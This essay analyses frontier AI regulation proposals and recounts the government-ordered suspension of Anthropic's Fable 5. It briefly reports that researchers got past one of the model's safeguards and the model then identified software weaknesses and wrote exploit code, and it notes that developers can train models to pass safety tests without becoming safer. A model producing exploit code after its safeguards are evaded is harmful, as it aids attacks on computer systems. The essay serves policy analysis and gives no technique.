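The accord may be more enforceable than it looks. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* mentions the argument that the Federal Trade Commission could punish companies for breaking public promises. But that would give companies a reason to promise as little as possible.

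### Amodei's agency and Hassabis's standards body

Two heads of AI companies have proposed going further. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants AI regulation to resemble aviation regulation, under which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify aircraft designs. His *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, called for compulsory tests by a qualified third party in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other dangers. The government could then block or reverse a release. Anthropic's summary of its detailed plan, also titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*, adds fines tied to worldwide revenue.

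In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy describe FINRA as an industry-funded organisation that oversees brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes starting with voluntary reviews and making them compulsory once the tests have proved effective.

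| | Amodei | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | A government agency, or private evaluators that the government authorises | A standards body with mostly industry funding, working with federal agencies |
| Which models | Those above 10²⁵ operations, from companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending | Any that score highly enough on the body's benchmarks |
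| Before release | Compulsory tests | Voluntary review of up to 30 days, compulsory later |
| Power to stop | The government can block or reverse a release | None at first; later, no access to the US market without a pass |

According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the main disagreement is over whether the government alone should make the final decision. The plans also differ in timing. Amodei's agency could block a model from the first day, though Anthropic's summary says policymakers could begin with a lighter approach. Who makes the final decision probably matters more in the long run. Companies that had to pay for one another's disasters would have a reason to be strict with one another, but nothing in Hassabis's plan makes them pay. Without that incentive, a body funded by developers may find it hard to fail their products.

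Both plans are stronger than a third one from OpenAI, whose proposed evaluator couldn't block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

Hassabis's idea has since lost its link to the government. Fortune (2026) cited a report that the Securities and Exchange Commission would oversee the new body, and explained that no other federal agency has explicit legal authority to delegate powers in this way. But *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that by late September the three companies were planning their own body. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that it would have no government oversight and would launch around the turn of the year. Such a body could publish a bad result, but it would have no legal power to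 keep a model off the market.

Here is how the schemes answer the four questions.

| Scheme | What harm counts | Before release? | Limit on people reached at once? | Who can stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Harm that spreads at scale, with no number | Yes | No, though the code suggests staging | The Commission, after release |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | More than 50 people or $1 billion in one incident | Developers publish their own assessment | No | Nobody |
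| Federal testing | Threats to national security, especially hacking | Yes, if the developer agrees | Trusted partners first, if the developer agrees | Nobody, under these schemes |
| White House accord | Cyber, biological and chemical threats, and loss of control | Yes, through the company's own controls | No | The company itself |
| Hassabis | Dangerous capabilities | Yes | No | The standards body, once passing is compulsory |
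| Amodei | Four catastrophic risks | Yes | No | The government |

Lawmakers and company heads are plainly worried about large events, though only California and New York quantify them, and no scheme focuses on the odds that one user faces. When Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed Hassabis's plan, he said the aim was to avoid "any one model drop that breaks the world", TechCentral reports. Yet, surprisingly, no scheme requires the simplest protection against such an event, which is to release the model to a small share of its users first.

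### How Fable 5 went out of use

Nobody had the power to block a release, but the US government found a way to reverse one. Anthropic released two models on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was for a small group of partners who defend computer systems. On 10 June, Amodei published his essay calling for a government power to block releases, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

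Two days later, the Commerce Department used export controls, a tool of national security law, against Anthropic (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026). The order arrived at 5:21 on Friday afternoon, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from using Fable and Mythos, and gave no details of the danger. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everybody.

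A report from Amazon caused the shutdown. Its researchers had got past one of Fable 5's safeguards, and the model had identified several software weaknesses for them and written code to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models could find the same weaknesses, and every model the company tested could write the same code. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but others could check this claim. If it is right, the shutdown prevented very little, because an attacker could have got the same help from other models.

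Anthropic then trained an additional filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more harmless requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after it became unavailable. The administration hadn't wanted a long ban. InfoQ (2026) quotes the White House adviser David Sacks as hoping that Anthropic would fix the problem and the model would return to general release "as soon as possible".

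### A control as a shared failure

A single letter had removed the same service from everyone at once, and no user could have prevented it by being careful. Anthropic wrote of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". That is probably the number of people who had access, since few could have come to depend on a three-day-old product. Users could also go back to Anthropic's older models.

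The partners using Mythos 5 may have lost more. InfoQ reports that Mythos had found 23,019 software issues, 6,202 of them serious. For two weeks, until the government let some American organisations resume on 26 June, an order intended to prevent cyberattacks kept defenders from using the model to repair such weaknesses.

Substitutes can also become unavailable at the same time. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government also asked OpenAI to offer its new model, GPT-5.6, only to vetted partners. A clinic that keeps a second company's model as a backup is protected against a fault at the first company, but it could still lose access to both models if an official has the same worry about each.

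A regulator can estimate when a shutdown is worth it. Suppose the imaginary assistant is worth $100 a year to each of its 100 million users, and a government suspends it for 19 days. The users lose about $520 million, slightly more than the $5 control costs in a year. Under pattern B, 19 days without the assistant would normally prevent about five expected deaths, worth $52 million. The suspension is therefore justified only if new evidence raises the chance of the flaw striking to at least ten times its usual level. At ten times the usual level, the chance is still only about 1 in 19,000 over the 19 days. A regulator who suspends the assistant on such evidence is therefore right to do so, even though it will almost always turn out that the flaw would not have struck.

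The loss would be much smaller if the government could order a partial stop. Anthropic already had a way to send suspicious requests to an older model, so officials could have asked for a stricter filter while other users kept their access. Blocking a model before release is even less disruptive, and sometimes it is the only chance to stop the model. The government could switch off Fable 5 because Anthropic ran it on servers that Anthropic controlled, but once a developer has published a model's weights, as the Chinese company Zhipu did with its latest model, no authority can recall them.

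TechCentral thinks that under Hassabis's plan, officials would have tested Fable 5 against a published protocol and followed an orderly process to repair later problems. But the plan wouldn't remove the government's power over exports. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, warned that the order had become "a standing policy tool" against any company that falls out of favour. Amodei wants the law to protect against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. That seems essential, since one bad decision to stop every copy of a widely used system could harm many users at once.

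### What waiting costs

Prior controls withhold a product's benefits from everyone at once. If the assistant is worth $100 a year to each user, a 30-day wait for its first version costs each user about $8, nearly as much as the $9 that a year's protection is worth. Delaying a later version costs less because people still have the old one. If the new version is worth $20 a year more than the old, the same wait costs $1.64, and the $5 control remains worthwhile.

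Delaying a release can also lead to deaths. Suppose the assistant catches illnesses early, and each year's new version would save 1,200 more lives a year than the one before. A 30-day wait would then lead to about 99 deaths. The control prevents 90 expected deaths, so someone who counts every death equally should reject the wait. But the deaths caused by the wait occur separately, while those the control prevents under pattern B would occur together. If clustered deaths count for a third more, the 90 count as 120 and the wait is justified.

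The deaths from waiting are also easy to overlook, because nobody can tell which patients the new version would have saved. A regulator who approved a version that killed a million people would be known to everybody, so regulators who want to avoid blame will tend to wait too long.

Amodei accepts that regulation reduces the benefits of products and that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions. For those reasons, Anthropic supported only disclosure rules in 2025, when it was still unclear how the dangers would appear and how to test for them. Amodei thinks the dangers are now clear enough for binding rules in four areas. This view is most convincing for cyberattacks, where there is already a record of what models can do. There is much less agreement about what a test for loss of control should measure, and a compulsory test that measured the wrong thing would cause delay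 without adding safety.

### One test for every model

If every developer has to pass the same official test, their models may end up with the same weaknesses. Suppose ten models share a fault that any test misses 10% of the time. If each developer uses its own test and the tests err independently, one faulty model gets through on average. There is a 65% chance that at least one does, but only a 1-in-10-billion chance that all ten do. With a single shared test, the average is still one, but there is a 90% chance that the test stops all ten models and a 10% chance that it lets them all through. The shared test concentrates the misses in one event, as pattern B does with deaths.

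Developers can also train a model to do well on a test without making it safer. Hassabis wants the standards body to write secret tests and replace them often, perhaps every quarter. The federal hacking tests are classified, which makes them harder to train for. But when a test is secret, outside researchers can't point out what it fails to cover.

Adding the official test to the developers' own tests would help more than replacing them. If the two kinds of test err independently, a faulty model gets through both only 1% of the time. Amodei's plan allows for several private evaluators, and the White House accord lets each company choose its auditor. The Cato Institute praises that freedom for avoiding the rigidity of government licensing. Letting companies choose could also produce a useful variety of tests. But developers might all pick the most lenient auditor, and then all their models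 would be subject to the same blind spots. A regulator could prevent this by assigning the auditors and changing them regularly.

### Large firms and small ones

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has warned that companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that work as a "moat" against competitors, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). His suspicion is reasonable because the best-known proposals come from the heads of the largest developers. If such rules make small rivals give up, more people will also depend on the models that remain.

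Both plans try to avoid this. Hassabis would exempt every model below the frontier, and Anthropic's thresholds leave out companies with modest revenue and research budgets. But under these exemptions, a cheap, fairly simple assistant with 100 million users might need no test, though a bad update to it could kill as many people as one from a leading laboratory. For shared failures, the number of users is a better basis for an exemption than computing power or benchmark scores, but only the European rules come close to using it.

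### When weak rules make things worse

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), by Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari, analyses a mathematical model of two companies that can each spend money on safety. One develops a general-purpose system, and the other adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine. In the model, a weak minimum safety standard for the second company alone can leave the final product less safe than no standard at all.

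In an invented example, the developer contributes 6 points of safety without a rule and the medical company contributes 2, so the product scores 8. If the law requires medical products to score at least 7, the developer can cut its contribution to 3 because it knows the medical company must make up the difference. The medical company then adds only the 4 points needed to reach 7.

The model covers the level of safety but not how failures cluster, and clustering makes the result worse. The developer's 6 points protected every product built on the system, while the medical company's 4 protect only its own. When safety work moves from the developer to downstream companies, more of the remaining faults are in the part that everybody shares.

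Laufer and colleagues also find that suitable standards for both companies can make the product safer and leave both better off, because each can rely on the other to do its part. The European act has duties for developers and for companies that use AI in high-risk products. This argument counts against the common suggestion that governments should regulate only the uses of AI and not the models themselves, but it doesn't count against the American schemes above, which concentrate on developers.

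### Review without the power to refuse

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, doubts that voluntary review achieves much. He argues that international banking standards worked because ignoring them brought real penalties, whereas with voluntary compliance "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard". The history of Fable 5 partly supports him. Anthropic says that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others helped test the model's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch. Three days after the launch, the US government withdrew the model because of a single report from another company. Either the earlier review hadn't covered what officials cared about, or they had no agreed way to act on what they learned.

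Still, review can change what a developer does even if nobody can block a release. A test that reveals a dangerous fault gives the developer a chance to fix it, and few companies would knowingly release an update that might kill a million customers. The power to block a release matters most when the evidence is uncertain and waiting is expensive. A developer racing its rivals may then accept a 1-in-10,000 risk of disaster, because it would pay for the harm only until it went bankrupt.

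The United States is unlikely to pass a law with that power soon. In November 2026 the Democrats won 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House of Representatives. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could get the 60 votes it would normally need in the Senate. But President Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Congress could even weaken the existing rules. A bipartisan draft from June would temporarily override some state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Anthropic opposes overriding them unless the federal law is at least as strong as the company's own plan.

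Wiblin sees signs that mandatory incident reports to Congress and "kill switches" for AI systems, two smaller measures, might attract enough votes to survive a veto. Incident reports could give regulators the evidence from near misses that they lack. A kill switch would need clear rules about who may use it and a way to turn off only the dangerous part of a service that millions of people rely on.
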